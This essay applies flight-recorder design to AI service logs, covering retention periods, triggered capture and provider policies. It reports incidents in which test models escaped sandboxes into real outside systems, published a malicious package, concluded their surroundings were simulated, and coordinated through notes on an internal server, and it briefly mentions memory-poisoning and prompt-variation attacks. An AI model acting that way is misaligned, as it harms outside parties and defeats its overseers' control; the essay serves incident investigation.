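# Flight Recorder Design Applied to AI Service Logs: Loop Recording, Triggered Capture and Recorder Independence

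## What does a flight recorder do, and what is an AI service log?

A flight recorder is a device in an aircraft that stores a running record of the flight, so that investigators can work out what happened in an accident or a near miss. Large airliners carry two. The flight data recorder (FDR) stores measurements such as altitude, airspeed and engine power. The cockpit voice recorder (CVR) stores the pilots' voices, their radio traffic and other cockpit sounds. The press calls both black boxes, although US rules require a bright orange or bright yellow case.

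An AI service is an AI model that a company offers to many users through an app or through a programming interface that other companies connect their software to. Its logs are the records its computers store as they run, such as what a user sent, what the model produced, which machine did the work and how long it took. When an AI service causes harm, investigators need those logs for the same reason that crash investigators need the two recorders. But engineers built flight recorders for investigators, while operators of AI services generally keep logs to bill customers, fix faults and catch abuse.

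### The two recorders in an aircraft

*Digital flight data recorders for transport category airplanes*, a US regulation in the online eCFR, lists 91 parameters for the FDR. An airliner built after 19 August 2002 must record the first 88, including the time, the altitude and the force the pilots apply to the controls. The last three cover the Boeing 737's rudder system and apply only to that aircraft.

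The CVR has four sound channels. Under US installation rules, as published by the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA, 2014), each of the two pilots has a channel, a microphone in the cockpit ceiling or panel feeds the third, and the fourth records other crew members or the loudspeaker system. *Cockpit Voice Recorders (CVR) and Flight Data Recorders (FDR)*, from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US air accidents, explains that investigators use much more than the speech and can often work out engine speed or the time of a system failure from background noise, clicks and pops. The CVR therefore picks up information that nobody listed in advance, unlike the FDR, which records only what its designers thought worth measuring.

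Both devices use loop recording, in which new data overwrites the oldest once the fixed-length store is full. The US minimum for the FDR is 25 hours of operation, but some units hold more. FLYING Magazine reported that the FDR from the Atlas Air cargo jet that crashed near Houston in 2019 contained about 54 hours of data from 17 flights.

FAA's *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026), a rule issued on 2 February, raises the minimum length of voice recording from 2 hours to 25 for new aircraft. FAA's *Requirements for Aircraft to be Equipped with 25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorders (CVR)*, a notice from August 2026, gives the compliance dates. Airliners built on or after 16 May 2025 must already have a 25-hour recorder. Under a 2024 act of Congress, operators of older airliners must replace two-hour recorders by 16 May 2030. Business jets and other smaller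 aircraft that must carry a CVR need a 25-hour one if they are built from February 2027 or February 2029, depending on their weight.

The International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency for aviation, adopted a 25-hour recording standard in 2016, before the US rule. The standard applies to commercial aircraft built after 1 January 2021 with a maximum take-off mass above 27,000 kilograms. The European Union uses the same date and weight, but the US rule also covers lighter aircraft.

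The two-hour loop failed mostly in incidents that nobody recognised as serious at the time. In July 2017 an Air Canada jet approaching San Francisco lined up with a taxiway instead of the runway, came down to 100 feet and flew over aircraft waiting there. The crew climbed away and landed safely. By the time the airline's officials understood how close the jet had come to a collision, the recorder had overwritten the relevant audio, and the NTSB had no direct evidence of what the pilots had seen or said to each other. The FAA cites an NTSB list of 14 events with overwritten recordings between 2003 and 2018, and the NTSB had counted at least 14 more by January 2024. In all of these events, whether the recording survived depended on the discovery delay, meaning the time between an incident and the moment someone starts looking for its record. The loop has to be longer than that delay, or someone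 has to stop the recorder before it overwrites the incident.

After milder incidents, someone has to stop the cockpit voice recorder (CVR) by hand. A CVR starts when the aircraft powers up and runs for as long as it has electricity, so it can record over the evidence while the aircraft is parked at the gate. In July 2026, the US regulator, the FAA, advised airlines to cut power to the CVR after any reportable event (Godlewski, 2026, *FAA Issues New Guidance to Prevent CVR Data Loss*). The advice followed the loss of the audio from Alaska Airlines Flight 1282, the Boeing 737 that lost a fuselage panel in flight in January 2024. For crashes, US installation rules require the recorder to stop automatically within ten minutes of impact. The European regulator, EASA, has dropped that requirement for recorders that hold 25 hours or more, which would have to run for another day before they erased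 the audio of a crash.

A flight recorder's storage must survive a crash. According to the NTSB, it can withstand an impact of 3,400 times the force of gravity lasting 6.5 milliseconds, a fire of 1,100 degrees Celsius for half an hour, and submersion to 20,000 feet. A beacon on the case emits an acoustic signal for 30 days once underwater. The data and voice recorders normally sit in separate containers as far back in the aircraft as practical, away from any place where a rear engine could crush them. Manufacturers may instead fit two combined units, each holding both data and voice, and put one near the cockpit.

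The armour protects a recording well against impact, fire and water. According to Tom's Hardware's *Investigators recover black boxes from UPS plane crash, detail data recovery process*, the NTSB extracted more than two hours of audio from the charred recorder of UPS Flight 2976, including the last 25 seconds of the flight. But the armour offers little protection against people. A crew can pull a circuit breaker to save a recording after an incident, and somebody who pulled the same breaker beforehand would prevent the recording from being made.

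An accident often begins with, or causes, an electrical failure, so the cockpit voice recorder (CVR) and the flight data recorder (FDR) both draw on the most reliable electrical circuit available. FAA rules forbid any wiring in which a single electrical failure outside the recorders could disable both. The CVR must also have a reserve power source that switches on automatically when other power stops and runs the recorder and the cockpit microphone for about ten minutes. US rules for helicopters, also in the eCFR, require the same ten minutes. The installation rule for airliner FDRs does not require a reserve, so after a total power failure the CVR may keep recording for some minutes after the FDR has stopped.

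**Decoding.** After a crash, investigators read out the recorders, not the airline. In the United States, they take both devices to the NTSB's laboratory in Washington. A country without a suitable laboratory can send them abroad. Ethiopia did this after the crash of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, and the French investigation bureau BEA received them, Aviation Today (2019) reported. The FDR's memory yields only a long string of ones and zeros. To turn it into altitudes and angles, the laboratory needs a document specific to that aircraft, as well as software that is partly its own and partly from the manufacturers (Aviation Today, 2019).

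Interpreting a CVR recording requires people who can recognise what they hear. For each investigation, the NTSB usually convenes a committee of representatives from the NTSB, the FAA, the airline, the makers of the aircraft and its engines, and the pilots' union. They listen together and write the transcript. US law forbids the NTSB to release the audio.

### The airline's own copy

Airlines also want data from routine flights, which they usually get from another device, the quick access recorder. It takes its input from the same data-collecting unit as the FDR, can sample more often, and may store more than 2,000 parameters. Staff retrieve the data with a memory card or over a mobile network and search it for unstable approaches, hard landings and early signs of wear. Regulators generally do not require the device, and it is not built to survive a crash.

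Aviation therefore keeps two sets of data about the same flight, one for investigations and one for the airline's routine monitoring. In FAA's *Investigative Technologies Aviation Rulemaking Committee Final Report* (2025), an industry committee called flight recorders "forensic by nature" and asked the regulator to make clear that an airline's routine data monitoring is a voluntary addition. Monitoring data can also help investigations. After the elevators on a British Airways Boeing 747 moved without a command, data from its quick access recorder led Boeing to redesign a valve across the fleet. Still, investigators don't have to rely on the airline's copy, because the flight recorder holds a separate one.

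### Where one request leaves records

An AI service has no single component that corresponds to the flight recorder. Suppose someone types a request into a phone assistant to find a cheap train to Leeds on Friday and put the journey in a calendar. The assistant is an agent, which is an AI system that produces text and also acts through tools, such as a browser or a command line. The request begins a session, which is one continuous use of the service, whether a short chat or an agent run lasting days. Services differ, but the request will typically pass through five places that can produce records.

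A request starts on the user's device, where the app may store the conversation locally, along with the time and any error reports. If the request comes through another company's product, it reaches the AI provider from that company's server, not directly from the device. The server may add instructions that the user never sees and may keep its own log of the full text, which the AI provider does not control.

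The message then reaches the provider's gateway, the server that receives incoming requests. The gateway checks the account or access key, applies usage limits, attaches an identifying number to the request and forwards it to an available machine. Its log typically holds the time, account, network address, model requested, message size and whether the request succeeded. This is enough to show that a session took place, but not necessarily what anyone wrote.

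Many services also run safety classifiers, which are separate and usually smaller models that score text for signs of misuse. They can examine the message before the main model receives it, the answer before it reaches the user, or a whole conversation hours later. Each check can record a score, a category and any action taken, such as a refusal or a referral to a human reviewer.

On the model server, software joins the message to the provider's standing instructions and the earlier conversation, then splits the combined text into tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. The model computes a probability for each possible next token, the software picks one, and the cycle repeats. Some of this output may be chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before it answers or acts. The server can log the model version, the settings, the token count and the text.

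An AI service log rarely keeps the activations, the numbers computed inside the model as it processes each token, because they take up far more space than the text. For example, a model with 100 layers that each pass on 10,000 numbers produces a million numbers per token, or 2 megabytes at two bytes each. The token itself takes up about four bytes as text, so storing all the activations would make the record around 500,000 times larger.

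The model needs a tool to search for trains. It writes a tool call that names the tool and gives the arguments, in this case Leeds, Friday and lowest price. Ordinary software around the model carries out the call and feeds the result back as new input. The model may then search again, compare fares and write to the calendar, with a new call each time. The provider's software can log every call and its result. The railway's website and the calendar company can also log them in their own files. A long agent run may have thousands of these steps.

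An investigator who wants the transcript (the ordered record of the session's inputs, tool calls, outputs and, where kept, chain of thought) may therefore have to assemble it from several stores that use different clocks and have different owners. Aviation has a small version of this problem. The eCFR rule requires the FDR to record either when a pilot presses the radio button or some other reference that lets investigators line up its data with the voice recording. In an AI service, the request's ID can do this within the provider's systems if every component passes it on, but the railway may be unable to match that ID to its own records.

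Most of these files resemble the quick access recorder much more than the FDR. They are detailed and convenient, and they sit on the operator's own computers. The operator chooses what they contain and how long to keep them, within the limits set by law and its contracts. An AI service does not automatically have a record that exists for outsiders, as the FDR does.

### Differences that matter for the design

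AI services operate on a much larger scale than aviation, which changes the economics of recording. The FAA expects about 28,000 aircraft to need recorders over the next three years, and it receives recorder data in about 75 investigations a year. A large AI service can have millions of sessions open at once, on machines that each serve many users, with no recorder dedicated to any one session. AI logs also identify people less reliably. A CVR gives each pilot a channel, and the airline knows who was on duty, but an AI provider may know a user only by an email address, or see only the access key of a business with thousands of customers.

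AI investigators may be able to rerun the system that failed, which crash investigators cannot do with a wrecked aircraft and its crew. An AI model is a file, so if the operator has kept the version involved, engineers can give it the recorded inputs again and watch what it does. The second run may not match the first, because the software normally picks tokens partly at random, small numerical differences between machines can change the text, and the websites that an agent visited may have changed. But engineers can repeat the run a thousand times and measure how often the harmful behaviour returns.

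| | Aircraft | AI service | Design choice affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | One aircraft and one crew for each pair of recorders | Millions of simultaneous sessions on shared machines | How much to keep, and for how long |
| Moment of harm | Usually a crash or a near miss at a known time | Often no clear moment; discovery may take months | What should trigger preservation |
| People on the record | A known crew of professionals | Users whom the operator often cannot identify | Privacy and access |
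| The machine afterwards | Often destroyed | Can run again, if the operator has kept the model and its inputs | What the log must contain |

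## Should an AI service overwrite its logs after a fixed time or keep them all?

The retention period is the time an operator keeps a record before deleting or overwriting it. As with cockpit recordings, a record that nobody sets aside is available to investigators only if the problem is discovered before the retention period ends. A provider that deletes its logs after 30 days can still examine them if a harm is discovered after three weeks, but will have deleted them if it is discovered after three months.

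A crash is discovered almost immediately, so even a two-hour loop is long enough. Harm from an AI service is usually more like the Air Canada near miss, which the airline was slow to recognise. The victim may not know that an AI system was involved, and the service keeps recording other sessions, which in a loop could overwrite the relevant logs.

A cockpit voice recorder's loop covers only the hours when the recorder has power, but an AI service runs day and night. Its operator deletes logs by calendar date, usually with a program that removes everything older than a set age. The hardware fixes the length of the loop in an aircraft, whereas the operator of an AI service can set it by policy and add disks when storage fills up.

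The retention period has to reach back to the first event that investigators need to see, which may come long before the harm. Suppose an attacker spends 60 days planting instructions in an agent's memory, the notes it carries from one session to the next, and the user notices ten days after the attacker stops. If the service keeps logs for 30 days, investigators get the last 20 days of the attack but lose the first 40, including the record of how the attacker got in. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026), a paper on reporting security incidents that involve agents, warns about compromises that attackers build up in small steps like this.

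### The January incident that came to light in August

The best test of the rule so far comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, disclosed that several of its models had escaped from a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two days later Anthropic began checking its own tests for anything similar.

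Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a staff review of 141,006 test runs in which a Claude model might have reached the internet. In this kind of test, a model has to break into a machine on a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Claude was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left a connection open. In three incidents, Claude models had broken into the real systems of outside organisations, the earliest in April.

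In August Anthropic was assembling transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, when it found a set of runs that the July search had missed. One contained a fourth incident, from January, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

The published dates are precise enough to test different retention periods. The April incidents were between 84 and 113 days old when the review began on 23 July. The January incident was between 182 and 242 days old when Anthropic found it.

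| Retention period | April incidents | January incident |
|---|---|---|
| 25 hours | Lost | Lost |
| 30 days | Lost | Lost |
| 90 days | Lost if they happened before 24 April | Lost |
| Six months | Kept | Lost |
| One year | Kept | Kept |

A six-month retention period would have been too short. Even a transcript from 31 January would have expired on 31 July, one day before the earliest date on which Anthropic could have found it.

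These transcripts came from Anthropic's own tests, which ran on separate machines with no access to customer data, so user privacy gave no reason to delete them early. The case is evidence about how long discovery can take, but it does not show that a record of the same behaviour in a customer's session would have survived. Under its standard terms for business customers, Anthropic would normally have deleted that record within 30 days.

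The four incidents came to light because a competitor's published account of its own failure prompted a search, not because somebody noticed the damage. The two organisations that Anthropic reached in July had not detected the intrusions, and neither Anthropic nor the partner that built the tests knew about the open connection until the review. In one incident, a model published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The registry's automatic defences removed the package after about an hour, but 15 real systems had already run it. Even this did not lead anyone back to the test. Nobody can set a retention period by predicting when something like the competitor's account will prompt a search.

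A loop can also be too short for a single session. The runs in the four incidents each lasted between about 10 and 34 hours of active work, so a 25-hour loop for each session would have erased the beginning of the longest run before it ended. The beginning of a run can matter a great deal. Early in the PyPI run, the model's chain of thought included the correct observation that publishing the package on the real internet would be a real attack, but then reached the conclusion that everything around the model was simulated. An investigator who had only the later hours would see only the assumption of a simulation and miss the earlier consideration of the alternative.

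Investigators also need the record for some time after they find it. In July Anthropic judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment, meaning their training to behave as intended. It changed its mind after further work, in which researchers restarted the models from chosen points in the transcripts, altered the evidence in front of them and watched whether their actions changed. From this and other work, Anthropic concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured carrying on, and had acted recklessly. METR's investigation was to run for at least eight weeks more, with access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. Investigators want such records because they need to see what a model normally did to tell whether its behaviour was unusual.

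Four incidents are a small sample, and the sample is biased towards short delays. Anthropic could find a January incident in August only because it still had the transcripts. An operator that deletes everything after 30 days can only find incidents in its logs that are less than 30 days old. If it then sets its retention period from its own past cases, it will conclude that 30 days is enough.

### What it costs to keep everything

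Storage cost gives little reason to delete text. Suppose a service handles a billion exchanges a day, each consisting of a user's message and the model's reply, and storage costs two US cents per gigabyte per month. Both figures are assumptions chosen for easy scaling. If an exchange averages 1,000 tokens at four bytes each, it takes up 4 kilobytes, so the service produces 4 terabytes of text a day and about 1.5 petabytes a year. Storing a year's text would cost about $29,000 a month. Backup copies and search indexes might multiply that several times, but the bill would still be small for a company of this size.

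An open-weight model, meaning one whose files anyone can download, might have 80 layers and 8,192 numbers per layer. By the same calculation as for the 100-layer model earlier, storing its activations would take 80 × 8,192 × 2 = 1,310,720 bytes, or about 1.3 megabytes, per token. This counts only the numbers passed from one layer to the next, and a model computes many others inside each layer.

| | Text | Activations |
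|---|---|---|
| One token | 4 bytes | 1.3 megabytes |
| One exchange of 1,000 tokens | 4 kilobytes | 1.3 gigabytes |
| One day, at a billion exchanges | 4 terabytes | 1.3 million terabytes |
| 30 days | 120 terabytes | 39 million terabytes |
| One year | 1,460 terabytes | 478 million terabytes |
| Monthly cost of storing that year | $29,000 | $9.6 billion |

Activations take up about 330,000 times as much space as the text, whatever the traffic, so a store large enough for a year of text would hold roughly 96 seconds of activations. The daily volume and the price could both be wrong by a factor of ten without changing this comparison.

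Agents produce longer records than chats. If an agent makes 200 tool calls in a run and each adds 10 kilobytes of new material, such as a web page or a program's output, the transcript comes to 2 megabytes, the same size as 500 ordinary exchanges. If Anthropic's 481 million transcripts averaged that size, they would fill about one petabyte and cost around $20,000 a month to store at the same assumed price.

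An agent's log can grow far larger if it stores the model's full input at every step, because the software around the model normally resends the whole conversation so far along with the latest result. Such a log saves the first web page 200 times, the second 199 times and so on, and the 2-megabyte run grows to about 200 megabytes. Storing only what is new at each step avoids this and loses nothing, provided the log also records any point at which the software shortened or summarised the conversation.

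Cost therefore favors a short loop for activations and other bulky internal data, while text can be kept much longer. OpenAI already keeps one kind of internal data only briefly. Its models can save intermediate numbers called key/value tensors to avoid processing the same opening text twice. According to OpenAI, these may be stored encrypted on the machine that computed them, and they expire within 24 hours.

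Losing the activations does limited harm if the operator has kept the transcripts and the exact version of the model, because engineers can use them to recompute nearly the same numbers. The operator has to keep the model file as long as any transcript that depends on it, but needs only one file for all the sessions that used that version.

### How long providers keep conversations now

The main providers set their retention periods by type of customer. Consumer apps keep saved chats for a long time because people want to return to them. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* and OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* describe nearly the same policy, under which the company keeps a chat until the user deletes it and then removes it from its systems within 30 days, with exceptions for legal and security reasons. Under the *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, Google deletes saved Gemini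 chats after 18 months unless the user chooses 3 months, 36 months or no automatic deletion.

Retention periods are shorter for businesses that use a model through its API. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* gives 30 days for inputs and outputs. OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs, which may contain prompts and responses, for up to 30 days. Google's *Abuse monitoring* gives 55 days for the Gemini API.

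All three companies can keep material for longer once their safety classifiers or reviewers have picked it out.

| Provider | Consumer chats | Data sent through the programming interface | Flagged or reviewed material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | 30 days | Text up to 2 years, classifier scores up to 7 years |
| OpenAI | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days; temporary chats up to 30 days | Up to 30 days | No fixed period; longer than 30 days where the law or the prevention of harm requires it |
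| Google | 18 months by default; temporary chats 72 hours | 55 days | Flagged prompts on Google Cloud up to 90 days; consumer chats seen by human reviewers up to 3 years |

Retention periods have exceptions. Some business customers have a zero data retention agreement, under which the provider does not store their inputs and outputs except in stated cases. A court can also order a company to keep data it would otherwise delete, as happened to OpenAI in its dispute with the New York Times.

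These periods fit the rule about discovery delay poorly. An agent that a business runs through the API can act on real systems for days, but the provider keeps its record for about a month, while the record of a consumer's recipe request may be kept for years. The business may keep its own logs, but an investigator would then depend on that business's logging practices.

In the consumer apps, the person who caused the harm may also control when the record is deleted. Someone who has used a chatbot to plan a fraud can delete the conversation the same evening, and the provider normally deletes its copy within 30 days unless a classifier has flagged it. A victim of bad advice can also destroy the evidence accidentally by clearing out old chats.

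The long retention periods for flagged material help only if a classifier flags the problem at the time. Anthropic also keeps classifier scores longer than the sessions themselves, so between the second and seventh year an investigator may be able to see that a session was scored as a violation but not read it to check whether the score was right.

Providers have begun to require a minimum retention period for their most capable models. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* has required 30 days of retention for the company's Mythos-class models since 9 June 2026, including for businesses that previously had no retention. Google keeps logs of all prompts and responses for up to 30 days when its cloud customers use certain Anthropic and OpenAI models, although some projects can obtain an exemption.

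Anthropic's reason was that some attacks can't be detected from a single request. In one technique, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one will get through. Each looks like an isolated oddity, so software can detect the pattern only by comparing them. Espionage campaigns may similarly be spread across many accounts. Keeping logs therefore helps a provider notice misuse as well as investigate it, and keeping them longer can shorten the delay before misuse is discovered. But a provider that keeps logs for 30 days can detect only patterns that form within 30 days, and an attacker who knows the limit can work slowly enough that no pattern forms in that time.

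### The six-month minimum in EU law

The European Union's AI Act requires logs from high-risk AI systems to be kept for at least six months. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 19 requires the provider to keep the logs it controls, and Article 26(6) puts the same duty on the organisation that uses the system.

The duty does not apply yet. Pustozerova and colleagues report that a 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the requirements for high-risk systems. The requirements will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as choosing between job applicants, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates. These articles do not cover a general chat assistant unless someone puts it to a high-risk use.

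Keeping logs for six months is much better than keeping them for 30 days. Had a six-month minimum applied to Anthropic's tests, it would have preserved the logs of the April incidents but not those of the January one. Pustozerova and colleagues warn more generally that the minimum period may end before anyone recognises a compromise that an attacker has built up gradually. They expect some operators to log more than the law requires for their own security. Others will probably treat the minimum as the standard, because EU privacy law requires a justification for each additional month of personal data, while the legal minimum already justifies the first six.

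### Default periods, extensions and tiers

An operator can keep different logs for different periods. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, propose that developers store complete activity logs for a default initial period and extend it if an incident needs further investigation. They also suggest a longer initial period where incidents are more likely or could be more severe because of the agent's task, such as helping with financial decisions; its tools, such as an account that can make purchases; or the material it processes, such as content about weapons.

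The extension does not help with an incident that nobody notices during the default period. It would have failed in the January case, because nobody had a reason to look at that run again at the end of February. The longer period for risky settings would have worked. The test instructed a capable model to break into computers with its usual safeguards switched off, so it clearly belonged in the highest tier before the run began. Keeping top-tier logs for one year would have preserved the records of all four incidents.

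Tiers have a weakness too, because someone must guess in advance where trouble will come from. An assistant that books train tickets seems less risky than an agent with access to a bank account, so its records will sit in the lowest tier, even if it leaks the user's calendar to a fraudulent ticket site. Records of incidents that are both unexpected and slow to emerge will still be lost. The operator can reduce this risk by assigning tiers based more on what an agent's tools allow it to do than on what the user has asked for.

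An extension should also cover sessions that are not yet under suspicion. Suppose Anthropic had kept its test transcripts for six months. If it had stopped all deletion on 23 July, when the review began, a run from the last week of January would have survived until August. If it had exempted only the runs its first search found, the January run would have been deleted, because that search missed it. Keeping text for a few extra weeks costs little, and nobody knows at the start of an investigation which records will matter.

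Amazon's cloud business, AWS, advises customers to set retention periods by each log's purpose. Its *AGENTOPS05-BP03 Implement structured logging and comprehensive audit trails* recommends keeping debugging logs for 7 to 14 days, operational logs for 30 to 90 days and legal compliance logs for one to seven years. According to the guidance, this cuts storage costs substantially. AWS places incident investigation in the operational tier, and deleting those logs after 90 days would have erased the records of the January incident and perhaps those of the April incidents. These periods are sensible for most software, but when agents can act on outside systems, the records that investigators need should be kept as long as compliance logs.

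An operator could also keep the full transcript for the first period, then delete the text and keep only the time, the account, the model version and the names of the tools the model called. An investigator can't tell from these details why an agent did something, but can establish that a session took place and which account to ask about. The details may also help the investigator find a fuller copy held by the customer or by the owner of a website the agent visited.

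### The case for deleting early

The risks of theft and legal demands are stronger arguments for short retention than cost. If traffic is steady, an intruder who copies two years of conversations gets about 24 times as much as one who copies 30 days of them. Those conversations may include medical worries, passwords pasted in by mistake and confidential business plans. Once a company has deleted a conversation, it can't be leaked or handed over to lawyers.

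Keeping every session for a year is also hard to reconcile with data minimisation, the principle in EU privacy law that an organisation should collect and keep no more personal data than its purpose requires. Very few sessions will ever figure in an investigation. Pustozerova and colleagues list the conflict between forensic value and data minimisation among the trade-offs that researchers have yet to examine in depth.

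After Anthropic imposed its 30-day minimum, companies in regulated industries also told it that a model with data retention was difficult for them to use. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that they may have to notify their own customers and rewrite contracts for each new outside company that holds their data. Banks and law firms also work under rules about who may see certain documents. In response, Anthropic announced a system in September 2026 that keeps the logs in the customer's own cloud account while automated software checks a rolling window of recent traffic. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) had reported on a comparable design from OpenAI a few weeks earlier. A customer that holds its own logs can in principle keep them for years, but it can also delete them.

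Large archives are also hard to search, which AWS gives as one reason for setting limits. The January incident supports this to some extent, because the transcript was on file in July but the first search missed it. Still, a failed search is a poor reason to delete logs, since Anthropic could search again because it still had the transcripts.

One reply to the privacy arguments is that providers already store some chats for years to improve their products. With a user's permission, Anthropic may keep chats for up to five years in the systems it uses to train new models. Google keeps chats that its human reviewers have seen for up to three years, even if the user deletes the originals. Both companies limit the risk by separating these copies from the user's identity. An archive for investigators could not copy this method exactly, because tracing a harm to its source requires linking a session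 to an account. The operator could store that link separately, encrypted with a key that it uses only when an investigation begins.

Who can read the logs matters as much as how long they are kept. Anthropic keeps logs for its most capable models for 30 days, and by default no employee can read the conversations. Only a small group can review them, after a flag or a similar cause, and each access is recorded in a log that reviewers cannot alter. Keeping a year of conversations under such controls may expose people less than keeping 30 days of conversations that any engineer can open. However, the logs could still be stolen, and the controls depend on the company being honest about its own staff.

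The right retention period depends on the type of record. For agents that can spend money, run code or reach outside systems, a year is a reasonable minimum, since it would have covered every delay in the Anthropic cases with about four months to spare. Aviation's move from 2 hours to 25 made the loop 12.5 times longer, and the same increase would turn 30 days into 375, just over a year. For ordinary chats, keeping logs sacrifices more privacy relative to the likely benefit, so a default of one to three months, extended when someone reports a harm, is easier to defend. Under that default, some harms will come to light only after the provider has deleted the record.

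## What should trigger preservation when nothing crashes?

An operator can use a short retention period for most sessions if it sets aside the ones that matter before it deletes the rest. This technique, called triggered capture, permanently saves a stretch of recording when a defined event occurs. Nearly every new car in the United States has an event data recorder, which keeps a few seconds of data from a crash and nothing from an ordinary journey. A crash is easy to define because it jolts the car. Harm from an AI service usually produces no such clear signal, so the operator has to choose other events as triggers, and every candidate either misses some harms or picks out large numbers of harmless sessions.

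### How a car's recorder works

Part 563 of Title 49 of the US Code of Federal Regulations distinguishes between capturing data and recording it. While a car is running, its event data recorder captures measurements such as speed and braking in a loop in temporary memory, where they last only seconds and are lost if the power fails. Recording means copying the contents of the loop into permanent memory.

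The recorder makes that copy when the car's speed changes by at least 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds, or when an airbag or another single-use restraint fires, whichever comes first. Even the hardest braking on a dry road slows a car by only about 5 km/h in that time, so normal driving does not trigger a copy.

The recorder also has to establish when the crash began, because the rule requires the rest of the data to be timed from that moment. In recorders that monitor the car continuously, "time zero" is the point at which the speed starts to change by more than 0.8 km/h within 20 milliseconds. The trigger requires a larger change, so the test for finding the start of a crash is more sensitive than the test for saving the data.

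The recorder saves data from before and after time zero. Under the original rule, this includes five seconds of speed, accelerator and brake readings from before the crash, taken twice a second, and up to a quarter of a second of the change in speed afterwards, taken 100 times a second. If an airbag fired, the recorder must lock the data so that no later event can overwrite it. It doesn't have to lock data from lesser events. It stores up to two of these, and the manufacturer may choose whether a full recorder overwrites an old one or ignores the new one.

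Five seconds of recording was too short. NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2024), a rule from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, cites a Virginia Tech study in which recorders missed the start of the driver's evasive steering in 64% of crashes at intersections, 80% of rear-end crashes and 88% of crashes in which the car left the road. A 20-second window would have covered the driver's actions in 90% of the driving data studied. The regulator therefore required 20 seconds at ten readings a second, or about 200 readings of each measurement instead of 10. Manufacturers objected that they would need more memory and backup power. NHTSA gave them more time in *Event Data Recorders* (2026), with a phase-in that starts in September 2028 and reaches all cars from the larger manufacturers in September 2031.

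The trigger also responds only to what happens to the car, not to people outside it, and a longer window does not fix this. If a 1,500-kilogram car travelling at 50 km/h hits a 75-kilogram pedestrian and carries them along, the car slows by only about 2.4 km/h. This is well below the threshold, so the recorder may save nothing unless an airbag fires. AI services have the same problem when an agent harms an outsider, because the operator's systems may keep working normally.

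### The same method in software

Programmers use triggered capture to find faults in software that runs for weeks at a time. *Flight Recorder in Go 1.25* (Amedee and Knyszek, 2025) describes a version for Go, a programming language common in web services. It keeps a record of a program's last few seconds of activity in memory, which the program can save when it detects a problem.

Amedee and Knyszek give the example of a game server that usually replies within microseconds but sometimes takes more than 100 milliseconds. They set the server to save the buffer the first time a reply took that long. The saved data showed that a background task had been blocking the other tasks while it waited for an answer from a different server. They recommend a buffer that covers about twice the length of the event being investigated, such as ten seconds for a fault that takes five.

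Large services are harder to record because each request passes through many machines, and no single buffer holds all of it. Engineers commonly limit the volume of data by tracing a random sample of requests, chosen before anyone knows how they will turn out. One widely used tool traces 0.1% of requests by default, so it will almost certainly miss any particular failed request. Engineers can also send every trace to a central store and choose there which ones to keep, but this takes 100 times the capacity of a 1% sample.

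Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *The Benefit of Hindsight*, built a system called Hindsight that makes the choice afterwards without sending everything to the centre. It works in five steps:

1. Each machine writes a detailed trace of every request into its own memory.
2. As a request moves between machines, it leaves a pointer on each one to the machine before it.
3. A machine that detects a symptom, such as an error or a slow reply, fires a trigger with the request's ID.
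4. A coordinating program follows the pointers and tells every machine involved to set its part of the trace aside.
5. The machines overwrite everything else, oldest first.

Tracing every request this way slowed the test applications by less than 3.5%. Zhang and colleagues expect a buffer of tens of seconds to be long enough, because they designed Hindsight for faults that quickly produce symptoms a program can recognise. Many harms from AI services meet neither condition. An operator can partly compensate by keeping text for a month or a year, but only an automatic trigger would be fast enough to save activations, because it would have to fire within a minute or two.

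Hindsight saves a whole request or none of it, because a trace with missing parts is nearly useless for finding a cause. The equivalent unit for an AI service is a complete session, including whatever the agent does after the trigger fires. Hindsight can also save related requests together, such as those waiting in the same queue. When too many triggers fire at once, it limits each type to a share of the capacity, so that a frequent one can't use up the capacity needed for a rare one. An AI service would need similar limits, or an attacker could fill its archive by setting off flags.

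### Candidate triggers for an AI service

| Trigger | What it catches | What it misses | When it fires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier flag | Text and actions that resemble known misuse | New kinds of harm; harmful sessions that look legitimate | Seconds to hours |
| Repeated tool errors | Agents that are stuck and may try another route | Harmful actions that work first time | Often before the harm |
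| Irreversible action | Payments, deletions, publication | Theft of data; bad advice | Immediately |
| User report | Harm that the user notices | Harm to other people; misuse by the user | Hours to months |
| Notice from a victim | Harm to outsiders | Victims who don't notice or can't identify the source | Days to months |
| Legal hold | Any relevant record that still exists | Records already deleted | Weeks to years |
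| Incident-reporting law | The gravest incidents | Most harm short of death or injury | After the developer recognises the incident |

Tool errors were an early sign of trouble before the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, though they look like a poor trigger because websites time out and programs fail all day without doing any harm. OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes an agent that needed a protein file for a training task on 12 May and could not reach it. The agent left a note on an internal server, asking any other agent that had the file to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, until the server became a message board.

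OpenAI later ran a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym, which asks models to write working attacks on software. The 198 tasks that no model had ever solved made up 22% of the test's 898 tasks but 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board. A trigger based on repeated failure at the same task would probably have preserved many of the relevant runs before any agent reached Hugging Face.

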